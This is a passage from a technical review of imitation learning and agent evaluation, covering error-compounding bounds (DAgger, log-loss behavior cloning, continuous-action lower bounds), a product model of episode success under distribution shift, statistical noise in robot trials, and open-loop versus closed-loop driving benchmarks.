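DAgger's gain was smaller in a handwriting task, in which the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its last guess as a clue to the next letter. Letter accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that earlier guesses affect only a small part of the input, since they don't change the image of the next letter.

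DAgger's guarantee depends on *recoverability*, which Ross and colleagues measure with a number *u*. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a policy with error rate ε on the states it visits itself, they prove that

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon .$$

The proof compares episodes in which the policy acts for the first *t* steps and the expert acts for the rest. Increasing *t* by one raises the expected cost by at most *u* times the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's at the added step. Summing these increases over all *T* steps gives the bound.

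If the driver can always undo a wrong turn in five steps, then *u* = 5, and the extra loss is at most 5 when ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100. But if a wrong turn at the start can send the robot down a staircase, *u* is about 100 and the bound is no better than *T*²ε. Recoverability depends on the task and on the expert's skill, so it can't be inferred from a policy's error rate.

The two bounds also use different error rates. For DAgger, ε is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class can achieve on all the states collected over the rounds. This may be well above the error on a set of expert recordings, because the collected states include difficult ones that earlier policies reached. DAgger's guarantee also requires a strongly convex training loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, and an expert who is available throughout.

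### Logarithmic loss

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavior cloning can sometimes avoid the penalty for long episodes without such help. The policy must assign a probability to each possible action, and training minimizes the *logarithmic loss*, the sum of log(1/*p*) over the recorded steps, where *p* is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. This loss is already standard, including in training language models.

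Their analysis replaces one-step error with η, the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, η is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the policy's own therefore does not increase η. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and *R*, the policy's expected return is at most *R*η below the expert's.

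Policies with the same one-step error can have very different values of η. Suppose each delivery is an episode of 100 steps. One robot copies the driver perfectly except on the 1% of deliveries that go to an annex, where every action is wrong. Another makes exactly one mistake, at a random step, on every delivery. Both have a one-step error of 1%, but η is 1% for the first robot and 100% for the second. If every step after a mistake adds 1 to the loss, their expected losses per episode are about 1 and 50.

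Foster and colleagues then show that logarithmic loss keeps whole-episode disagreement small. For a finite class Π of candidate policies and *n* demonstrations, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound does not depend on the episode length *T*. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded deliveries, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 per delivered parcel, the robot's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the driver's, whether a delivery takes 100 decisions or 10,000. The standard analysis of behavior cloning gives a bound with an extra factor of *T*.

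This result rests on several assumptions:

- The class of candidate policies includes the expert's own policy.
- The expert is deterministic. If the expert's choices vary at random, the guaranteed gap shrinks more slowly, like 1/√*n*. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with *T*².
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to *T*, and the penalty for length returns. In this case DAgger can do better than behavior cloning.
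- The range of total reward, *R*, does not grow with the episode. If each step carries a reward of up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the bound grows linearly.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. After they rescaled the rewards to remove the effect of episode length, the gap between the copy and the expert did not grow as episodes got longer. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

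They also expect interaction with an expert to have benefits that their theory leaves out, for instance when no candidate policy matches the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) develops interactive methods for that case.

None of this overturns the quadratic bound, which takes ε as given. A policy that has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers from its first mistake still loses about 37 steps of a 100-step episode on average, whatever loss function it was trained with. Foster and colleagues show that enough demonstrations and the right loss function produce a policy that rarely makes that first mistake.

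### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements works for a robot that chooses between left, right and straight on, but not for one that chooses a steering angle, because a policy that turns 12.01 degrees where the driver turned 12.00 counts as disagreeing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the size of the error falls to about 1/*n* after *n* examples but the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The disagreement rate ε is therefore 1, and the bound *T*²ε is far above the largest possible loss.

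They therefore measure the size of the errors, and show that small ones can grow exponentially even in systems that look harmless. A system here has states **x** and actions **u**, both lists of numbers. It is stable in their sense if, for any two runs, the distance between the states satisfies

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}_{t+1}-\mathbf{x}'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert \mathbf{x}_1-\mathbf{x}'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\lVert \mathbf{u}_k-\mathbf{u}'_k\rVert, \qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

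Simchowitz and colleagues require the effect of every disturbance to fade, both when the actions are fixed in advance and when the expert is in control. With ρ = 0.9, less than 1% of the bound on that effect remains after 50 steps.

Their theorem concerns policies that they call simple. Such a policy looks only at the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise in its actions is the same in every state. They construct a family of tasks on which the average action error on the expert's states can be brought down to a small value εₙ. Yet every algorithm that learns a simple policy from demonstrations alone has, on at least one of the tasks, an execution error of at least

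$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where *c* is a constant, and *L* and *M* limit how sharply the policy's average action can change. The factor 1.05^*T* is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, although the second term caps the growth.

A one-number example from the paper shows the mechanism. Let *x* be the robot's distance from the middle of the corridor, and suppose

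$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + u_t ,$$

where the sign is fixed but the learner doesn't know it. The expert keeps *x* at zero, so the recordings give no clue. A policy that steers in proportion to its distance, with *u* = *kx*, multiplies that distance at each step by *k* + 1.1 or by *k* − 1.1, depending on the sign. No value of *k* makes both factors smaller than 1.1 in size. In at least one of the two cases, a deviation of 0.001 therefore grows to about 14 or more within 100 steps.

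This example is unstable without control, but the theorem uses pairs of two-dimensional systems that are stable without it. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not match the demonstrations, and any simple policy that does match them makes one of the two systems unstable. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a standard policy on their construction, its execution error rose during training while its error on held-out data fell.

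More complicated policies can avoid this growth in error. In the one-number example, a policy that alternates between *k* = −1.1 and *k* = 1.1 brings the distance to zero within two steps, because one of the two values cancels the unknown factor. But if a system can be unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the worst-case error of any algorithm that learns only from recordings grows at least like 2^*T* until it reaches a ceiling.

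### Action chunks and deliberate noise

Robot engineers already used action chunking and exploratory data collection, which both seem to help with continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) works out when each one prevents errors from growing exponentially.

In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. If the system is stable without feedback, a deviation shrinks during each chunk, before the policy can react to it wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the error over a whole episode is at most a constant, independent of *T*, times the error on the expert's states. They measure both errors as squared distances and cap the episode error at each step. The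 required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of quantities that describe the system and the policy.

The proof also assumes that the policy's actions don't change too abruptly with the state, and that a stable combination of some policy and some simulated system would produce its chunks. Engineers have no general way to guarantee the second assumption. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action gives no protection.

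In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing longer chunks of actions raised the success rate considerably. Each action was a target position for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller kept the hand stable as it moved there. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body without that stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

For systems that may be unstable, Zhang and colleagues analyze *noise injection*. During some demonstrations, engineers add random noise to the expert's actions but record the intended actions, so the recordings show how the expert responds after being pushed off course. Because the noise enters the system through the actions, as a policy's mistakes do, it pushes the system hardest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest.

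When half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the bound on the episode error grows linearly with *T*. The bound requires smooth dynamics, smooth policies and an expert who keeps the system stable. Clean demonstrations are needed because the noise moves the average path away from the expert's normal one. In simulation, noise injection did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, even though the engineers collected all the data before training.

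### How the results fit together

| Result | Error or data it starts from | Main conditions | Effect of episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Disagreement rate on the expert's states | Cost of 0 to 1 per step | Loss at most proportional to *T*² |
| Ross and colleagues | Disagreement rate on the states collected by DAgger | Expert on call; one mistake costs at most *u* | At most proportional to *uT* |
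| Foster and colleagues | Number of demonstrations | Deterministic expert within the policy class; shared parameters | None if the reward range is fixed |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Size of action errors on the expert's states | Continuous actions; simple policy; unknown dynamics | In the worst case, at least 1.05^*T*, up to a ceiling |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | Size of action errors on the expert's states | System stable without feedback; long enough chunks | None |
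| Zhang and colleagues, noise | Size of action errors on clean and noisy demonstrations | Expert keeps the system stable; smoothness | At most proportional to *T* |

The greatest apparent conflict is between Foster and colleagues, who find no penalty for episode length, and Simchowitz and colleagues, who find an exponential one. Rounding every steering angle to the nearest degree would make the actions discrete, so the policy could match the rounded actions exactly. But the rounding would leave an error of up to half a degree, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can also compound exponentially. Their theorem does not apply to a program that chooses words or chess moves, because those actions are already discrete.

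A worst-case lower bound like the table's shows that every algorithm of a certain type fails on at least one task in a family, though the task may differ from one algorithm to another. It does not show whether such tasks occur in corridors, kitchens or warehouses, or how often.

### What bounds leave open

A bound on losses is not enough to produce a linear trend, and neither were the older bounds on classifiers' accuracy. Predicting one score from another requires something close to an equation, and these theorems mostly supply inequalities. Suppose two policies have one-step errors of 0.1% and 0.2% over 100 steps, and the expert has no losses. The quadratic bound limits their losses to 10 and 20, but the policy with the higher error could still have the better return, for example if its mistakes come late or are easy to undo.

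Stronger assumptions, such as treating success as a product of step accuracies, can give an equation relating one-step error to episode loss. Such an equation may also hold approximately within a group of agents that share a task, an action space and a training loss, if they tend to make mistakes at similar points and recover equally well. The theorems neither guarantee this nor rule it out.

In sequential decision-making, unlike in classification, a change of environment can also change how many steps are lost per mistake. Suppose the robot loses two steps per mistake in a carpeted office and ten in a hospital with polished floors and beds in the corridors. A policy with a one-step error of 1% in both places would lose about 2 steps out of 100 in the office and about 10 in the hospital. If every policy lost five times as many steps per mistake in the hospital, the policies' returns could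 still follow a line, with a different slope. But if only some policies could recover on polished floors, policies with equal scores in the office would score very differently in the hospital.

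## A worked model of a linear trend passed through an episode

Suppose a group of agents follows a linear trend at single steps, so that the accuracy of an agent's individual decisions in familiar buildings predicts their accuracy in unfamiliar ones. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates what happens to that trend over whole episodes. Real agents violate the calculation's assumptions in ways described at the end of the section.

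In this model an episode succeeds only if all *T* steps are right. An agent gets each step right with probability *a*, regardless of what came before, so its success rate is

$$S = a^T .$$

Reliability engineers use the same product for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, under the stated assumptions that step accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Success falls to a chosen level *s* at episode length *T* = ln *s* / ln *a*. With a step accuracy of 99%, success falls to one half after 69 steps. With 99.9%, it takes 693 steps, so raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point allows episodes about ten times as long at the same success rate.

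The *a* in the formula is accuracy in the states the agent reaches while still on course. Accuracy on an expert's recordings can be a poor substitute. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares policies trained by imitation on a cheap robot arm. The policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

### The same shift for every agent

Let the new environment lower every agent's step accuracy by half a unit on the probit scale:

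$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \Phi^{-1}(a_{\mathrm{ID}}) - 0.5 .$$

On single steps, the agents then lie exactly on a line with slope 1. Over 50-step episodes, three of them score as follows.

| Step accuracy, ID | Step accuracy, OOD | Episode success, ID (probit) | Episode success, OOD (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.7% (−1.43) | 0.12% (−3.04) |
| 99% | 96.6% | 60.5% (0.27) | 17.8% (−0.92) |
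| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% (1.66) | 78.6% (0.79) |

The losses of about 8, 43 and 17 percentage points show no obvious pattern, but on probit axes the three agents fall almost on a straight line. The slope is 1.25 between the weaker two agents and 1.23 between the stronger two. A line through the weaker two predicts 79.3% for the strongest agent, which is less than one percentage point too high. However, the slope keeps falling as agents improve, to about 1.16 between step accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99%.

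A forecaster still has to fit the line to episode-level results. Starting from the middle agent's result and reusing the step-level slope of 1, they would predict 68% for the strongest agent, about 11 points too low.

Another simple shift multiplies every agent's step error ε by the same factor *c*. As long as *c*ε is small,

$$S_{\mathrm{OOD}} = (1-c\varepsilon)^T \approx e^{-c\varepsilon T} \approx S_{\mathrm{ID}}^{\,c} .$$

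If the error rate doubles, agents with ID success of 90%, 50% and 10% have OOD success of about 81%, 25% and 1%. On probit axes these points lie on a slight curve, with a slope of 1.29 at the low end and 1.21 at the high end. They would lie on a straight line if both axes plotted ln(−ln *S*), because taking logarithms twice turns the power *c* into an added constant. A curve on a probit plot may therefore come from the choice of axes, even when the shift multiplies every agent's error rate by the same factor.

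The relation between the two success rates no longer depends on episode length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) uses a version of the model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling either the task length or the error rate then squares the success rate. For these agents, a new environment with twice the error rate is equivalent to a task of twice the length in the old one.

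This equivalence holds only if the shift multiplies every step error by the same factor, but a fixed probit shift multiplies smaller errors by more. In the table above, the weakest agent's step error grows by a factor of 2.5 and the strongest agent's by 4.8. Recht and colleagues saw the same tendency in CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the error rates of better networks grew by a larger factor. Episode length therefore affects OOD success even when ID success is the same, because an agent needs a smaller step error to reach the same success rate in longer episodes. An agent that succeeds in 60.5% of ID episodes would succeed in about 31% of OOD episodes if they last 5 steps, 18% if they last 50 and 9% if they last 500. A plot that pools short and long tasks would show scatter even though every agent underwent the same shift.

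An episode breaks one of the four conditions behind the linear trends for classifiers, because one wrong step fails the whole episode and the result is therefore not an average over separate examples. The trend is still usable under both kinds of shift because *a^T* rises with *a*. If ID step accuracy determines OOD step accuracy, then ID success determines OOD success for any given *T*, and compounding can only bend or steepen the curve that connects them.

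### A shift that differs between agents

Now take two delivery robots that each make a mistake on 1% of steps in their offices. One drives down the center of the corridor and the other keeps close to the wall. In the hospital, staff park beds along the walls. Both robots err on 1% of steps in open corridor and on 6% of steps beside a bed. But the center-driving robot spends 10% of its steps beside beds, and the wall-following robot spends 30%. Their OOD step errors are therefore

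$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 6\% = 1.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 6\% = 2.5\% .$$

| Steps per episode | Office, either robot | Hospital, center-driving | Hospital, wall-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

A difference of one percentage point per step grows to 19 points at 50 steps. The gap shrinks in longer episodes only because both robots' success rates approach zero. On the probit scale, it keeps growing, from 0.3 at 10 steps to 1.0 at 300.

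No test in the offices would have distinguished these robots, however many episodes it included. Following the wall does not reduce success where there are no beds, so the two have the same ID success at every episode length. Policy-dependent states can destroy a trend in this way, when a behavior that makes no difference in training determines how much of the new difficulty an agent encounters.

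The robots violate the condition that every model takes the same test, since hard steps make up 10% of one robot's test and 30% of the other's. They also violate the condition that the shift does not depend on the model. Yet they fail in the same places at the same rates, so shared weaknesses are not enough to keep agents on one line.

Robots that copy the same driver probably keep the same distance from the wall and encounter beds equally often, so the robots copying each driver could still fall on their own line.

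Small departures from the step-level line also have a larger effect over an episode. An agent with 99% ID step accuracy has an OOD step accuracy of 97.3% if it lies 0.1 probit units above the line of the previous example, and 95.8% if it lies 0.1 below. Few people would notice this difference on a plot, but over 50 steps it results in success rates of 25% and 12%. Episodes widen the gaps between strong and weak agents on the probit scale as well, so R² may hardly change while forecasts in percentage points get much worse.

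### Floors, ceilings and misleading averages

Success rates are bounded, so very different agents get nearly the same score near a bound. Two agents with step errors of 0.01% and 0.05% succeed in 99.5% and 97.5% of 50-step ID episodes. After the half-unit probit shift, their success rates are 96.8% and 87.7%. In a test of 20 ID episodes, both would score 20 out of 20 more than half the time, so the test would often not reveal the difference between them, which grows to nine points in the new environment.

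This problem is more likely with simple tasks. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), all the policies that learned to reach for an object had almost perfect scores in training. Scores varied more on the harder task of pushing an object.

On long deliveries, both hospital robots succeed so rarely that they become indistinguishable. If each attempted 20 deliveries of 300 steps, there would be an 80% chance that neither completed one. A low score also limits how far an agent's score can fall. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests fourteen robot policies on 8,000 pairs of cases, one of each pair with a change introduced while the robot is working. SmolVLA, the policy with the smallest overall drop, succeeded in only 26.1% of the unchanged cases, and it failed 56.1% of those when the change was introduced. These failures make up 14.6%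 of all pairs, which exceeds the 13.4-point overall drop of the much stronger MolmoAct2, from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA's overall drop was smaller than 14.6 points because it also succeeded in some changed cases after failing the unchanged versions.

Probit axes also create a problem because they put scores of 0% and 100% infinitely far away. One common fix adds half a success and half a failure to every agent's record. An agent with 20 successes in 20 episodes then appears at 1.98, and one with 200 in 200 at 2.81, so the position of an agent with a perfect record depends on how many episodes the researchers ran. Dropping agents that score 0% or 100% is no safer, because among weak agents it removes the unlucky ones that never succeeded and keeps equally weak ones that happened to succeed once.

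Agents that behave very differently can also have the same mean return. A mean return of 0.5 could belong to a robot that carries every parcel halfway, to one that delivers each parcel with probability one half, or to one that always delivers on half of its routes and never on the rest. Suppose the step error doubles. A robot with even odds on every route falls to 25%, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time on half of its routes and 0.1% on the others stays at 49.9%. The two robots have the same ID score, but their scores after the change differ by 25 points. For the robot that stops halfway, the result depends on whether the engineers give credit for partial progress. If they do, its return is no longer the probability of passing a threshold, and the probit scale in the Gaussian theorem came from that probability.

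Running each route twice distinguishes the last two robots. The one with even odds on every route succeeds in both runs on 25% of routes, and the one that has mastered half the routes does so on about 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. In 83% of cases, a system's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model with independent runs, in which the chance of success depends only on the system and the task's length, predicts about 60%. An average success rate over these tasks therefore often combines tasks that a system consistently completes with tasks that it consistently fails.

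### Noise from too few episodes

The usual 95% interval for a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent episodes is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For 20 episodes at a 50% success rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 22 percentage points either way. For a classifier with 50% accuracy on 10,000 test images, it is about one point either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many episodes, which are easier to collect in a simulator than on a real robot.

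Small samples are common enough in robotics that several papers warn about them. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task and treats each task's score as a coarse indicator. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about individual tasks, which narrows the margin of error to about ten percentage points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives a pancake-making example in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, which leaves an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

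*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, and its team acknowledges that the results may miss small effects. Its intervals also leave out the randomness of training, because they describe one trained network, and a second training run on the same data could produce a better or worse one. The team also warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, in a passage quoted in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

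Estimating success rates from few episodes flattens the fitted line and lowers R². Suppose the agents' true success rates lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.25 on the probit scale, and 95% of the ID rates are between 16% and 84%. With 20 episodes per agent in each environment, the fitted slope would be about 0.95 and R² about 0.63. With 200 episodes, they would be about 1.21 and 0.95. The slope flattens because some of the agents with the best ID scores were merely lucky, and their luck does not carry over to the OOD test. These figures apply the noise of a 50% success rate to every agent. Other rates are noisier on the probit scale, so actual results would be somewhat worse. An R² of 0.6 from 20 episodes per agent is therefore compatible with a perfect underlying relation.

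The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), robots in a simulated factory do a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the previous ones left. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, so the paper recommends using whole runs as the unit or accounting for the dependence. Similarly, if a robot makes five attempts on each of four routes, and always or never succeeds on a given route, its 20 episodes count as only four observations for estimating success on other routes. At 50% success, the interval is then about 49 points either way.

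One way to avoid running many whole episodes is to score individual steps and predict episode success from their accuracy, *a*. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates step accuracy on a random subset of the moves in a Towers of Hanoi puzzle before attempting the full puzzle. Raising *a* to the *T*th power magnifies any uncertainty about it. Ten mistakes in 1,000 steps give a 95% interval for the step error of about 0.5% to 1.8%, using Wilson's formula, which suits rates near 0 or 1. The predicted success over 100 steps then ranges from 16% to 58%. The same 1,000 steps would make up ten whole episodes. For four successes in ten, a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 17% to 69%. Scoring steps therefore narrows the interval only modestly, and only if the product model is right.

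### What the product model leaves out

Real agents sometimes repair a mistake before it does any harm. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its mistakes this way, its success rate is (1 − (1 − *r*)ε)^*T*. With a 1% step error and 100 steps, success is 37% without repairs, 61% if the agent repairs half of its mistakes, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. A new environment that makes mistakes harder to undo, so that the agent repairs half of them instead of nine in ten, could lower success from 90% to 61% without causing more mistakes. Agents would still follow one curve if *r* fell equally for all of them.

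Mistakes also cluster. The robot that copies its driver perfectly except on the 1% of deliveries to the annex has a step error of 1% and succeeds on 99% of deliveries, whereas the product model predicts 37% over 100 steps. One mistake can also make others more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that language models that answer without a reasoning stage make more errors when the record of their earlier answers contains errors. In a task where a single mistake means failure, these later errors don't affect the success rate, but they raise the average step error over complete runs. A forecast that used that average to compute *a^T* would therefore be too pessimistic.

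Steps also differ in difficulty, and the effect on success depends on whether the hard steps are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. Ninety steps with a 1% error rate and ten with 6% give a success rate of 21.8%, almost the same as 100 steps at the average rate of 1.5% (22.1%). If instead half of the tasks have a step error of 0.5% throughout and the other half 2.5%, the average is still 1.5%, but success is 34% over 100 steps and 11% over 300, where the product model predicts 1%. Most of these successes come from the easy tasks. Comparing step counts across domains is riskier still. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling bodies can break down on tasks of only a few actions, while web agents handle similar numbers.

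A success rate that falls more slowly than *a^T* may therefore mean that tasks differ, or that agents become more reliable as a task proceeds. Ord raises the first possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a single success rate per task length often cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce exactly the same curve as one from a commonly fitted family, unless that curve is too steep.

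If the chance of failure is constant within each task, two separate runs of a task both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a task twice as long, provided that the mix of difficulties does not change with length. Using this comparison on METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any AI system. For the five strongest systems in the older of two data releases, the comparison suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. A rising rate could reflect compounding errors, or tasks whose difficulty for AI systems grows faster than the time humans need. METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations because they contain no task at more than one length.

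## Experiments comparing one-step scores with results over whole runs

The product model assumes how step accuracy determines episode success, but several research groups have measured both for the same systems. An *open-loop* evaluation uses a score such as one-step error on held-back recordings, where the policy's actions cannot change what comes next. A *closed-loop* evaluation uses a score such as return, measured while the policy acts and its actions determine what it faces next.

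These experiments test an assumption behind many forecasts, that an agent with better one-step scores also does better over whole episodes. None of them was designed to compare ID with OOD environments, but if the assumption fails in familiar conditions, a linear trend in one-step accuracy is of little help in predicting returns in unfamiliar ones.

### Neighboring checkpoints of one network

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to copy experts that controlled simulated bodies. Their main example is the two-legged Walker2d. They made the copying as easy as they could. The expert always took the same action in the same state, the physics had no randomness, and the learner trained on 1,000 expert episodes of 1,000 steps each. The learner's network was of a type that could represent the expert's policy.

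During training they saved copies of the network's weights, called *checkpoints*, and ran each one in the simulator. One-step error on held-back recordings fell smoothly, but the return swung sharply, even between checkpoints a single training step apart. They also shifted the weights of one good checkpoint slightly in two directions that the next training step might have taken. One-step error changed smoothly across these shifted copies, while the average return over 20 episodes varied erratically.

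When Miller and colleagues tested classifiers after every pass through the training data, the checkpoints moved along the existing line. On a plot of return against one-step error, late Walker2d checkpoints would instead form a nearly vertical streak, so a checkpoint's one-step error would not predict how well it walks.

Block and colleagues tested 278 variations of the training setup to find the cause of the swings in return. Larger networks, transformers and standard methods against overfitting did not stop them. Neither did an unlimited supply of fresh expert episodes, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause. Reducing the noise in training helped. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each adjustment of the weights from a small random batch of examples, so every adjustment contains some random error. Much larger batches and a rapidly shrinking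 step size both reduced the swings, but they slowed training.

A toy model from the paper shows how this noise can ruin the return and barely affect the one-step error. The policy has a single weight θ, and the expert's value is μ. The training loss is ½(θ − μ)², which is smooth. The reward has a cliff:

$$J(\theta) = \begin{cases} -(\theta-\mu)^2 & \text{if } |\theta-\mu| \le \epsilon, \\ -C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

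where *C* is large. The cliff stands for an event such as a fall, which is a real danger if the expert itself walks close to overbalancing.

Suppose the cliff is at ε = 0.1, and training noise scatters θ around μ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average loss is 0.005, but about 32% of checkpoints are over the cliff. If the standard deviation falls to 0.03, fewer than 0.1% of checkpoints are over the cliff. The average loss drops to 0.00045, a change that would hardly show on a training curve.

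The cheapest remedy is to average the weights over training. With θ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the weights after step *t*, the averaged weights follow

$$\tilde\theta^{(t+1)} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta^{(t)} + \gamma\,\theta^{(t+1)},$$

where γ is a small number. Random errors from different steps partly cancel. In every setup that Block and colleagues tried, averaging greatly reduced the swings and never lowered the return. It needs no new demonstrations and no expert on call.

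Some of the irregularity in closed-loop results therefore comes from training and can be avoided. A plot with one checkpoint per agent mixes differences between agents with random variation from when each training run stopped. Researchers can average weights or test several checkpoints per agent before attributing the scatter to the environment. Some scatter may remain, as it did on Camelyon17 after averaging over training runs.

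The size of the swings depends on the task. They were milder on some other bodies, including Humanoid, even though Humanoid agents often fell in the handovers of Lan and colleagues. In an independent check, the swings were harmless for a simulated quadcopter. They were also smaller with shallower networks. In a small informal trial, noise injection seemed to reduce them considerably, which fits the theory of Zhang and colleagues.

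Block and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small 270-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Neighboring checkpoints generated stories that began identically and then diverged, with a boy and his dog fighting over a ball in one version and sharing it in another. But this experiment counted disagreements and did not measure quality. Two different stories can be equally good, so a disagreement is not a clear sign of failure in the way that a walker's fall is.

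### Planned paths and driven routes

Recordings of human driving are plentiful, and an open-loop test on them is fast and repeatable. A closed-loop test in the CARLA driving simulator can take hours per model. Developers would save a lot of work if open-loop results predicted closed-loop results.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to doubt that one-step scores predict how well a model drives over a whole run. The familiar one is that the car's own steering can take it to places absent from the recordings. The second, which applies even when errors don't compound, is that most recorded driving is straight and at a steady speed, so a model can raise its average score by doing better on these easy stretches while getting worse in the rare situations that cause crashes.

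The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between the path a model plans and the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this score predicts closed-loop driving poorly. Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving quality, and the method that ranked first in the open-loop part of a 2023 driving competition did poorly in the closed-loop part. Another group reached state-of-the-art displacement error on nuScenes, a driving dataset, with a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration. According to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), about 75% of nuScenes scenarios are trivial straight driving, which helps explain how a model with no view of the road did so well.

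Wang and colleagues collected published results for newer driving methods. For seven of them, they compared displacement error with the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the opposite order). A low error is good, so a useful error measure would have a correlation near −1 with the driving score. They report −0.36, but the seven pairs of numbers they print give −0.14. Either value is compatible with no relation. The result also depends heavily on TCP, the method with the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without it, the correlation is +0.37.

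A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, does much better. It takes a model's plan for the next four seconds and simulates a car following it, while the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The score combines safety and progress:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

*NC* measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, *DAC* whether it stays on the drivable area, *TTC* whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, *C* comfort, and *EP* progress along the route. *NC* and *DAC* multiply the other terms, so a collision that is the car's fault reduces the plan's score to zero.

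The closed-loop driving score is also a product. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 42. The next table gives Wang and colleagues' figures for the eight methods with results on both benchmarks. It omits comfort, on which all eight score at least 99.9.

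| Method | *NC* | *DAC* | *TTC* | *EP* | NAVSIM score | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
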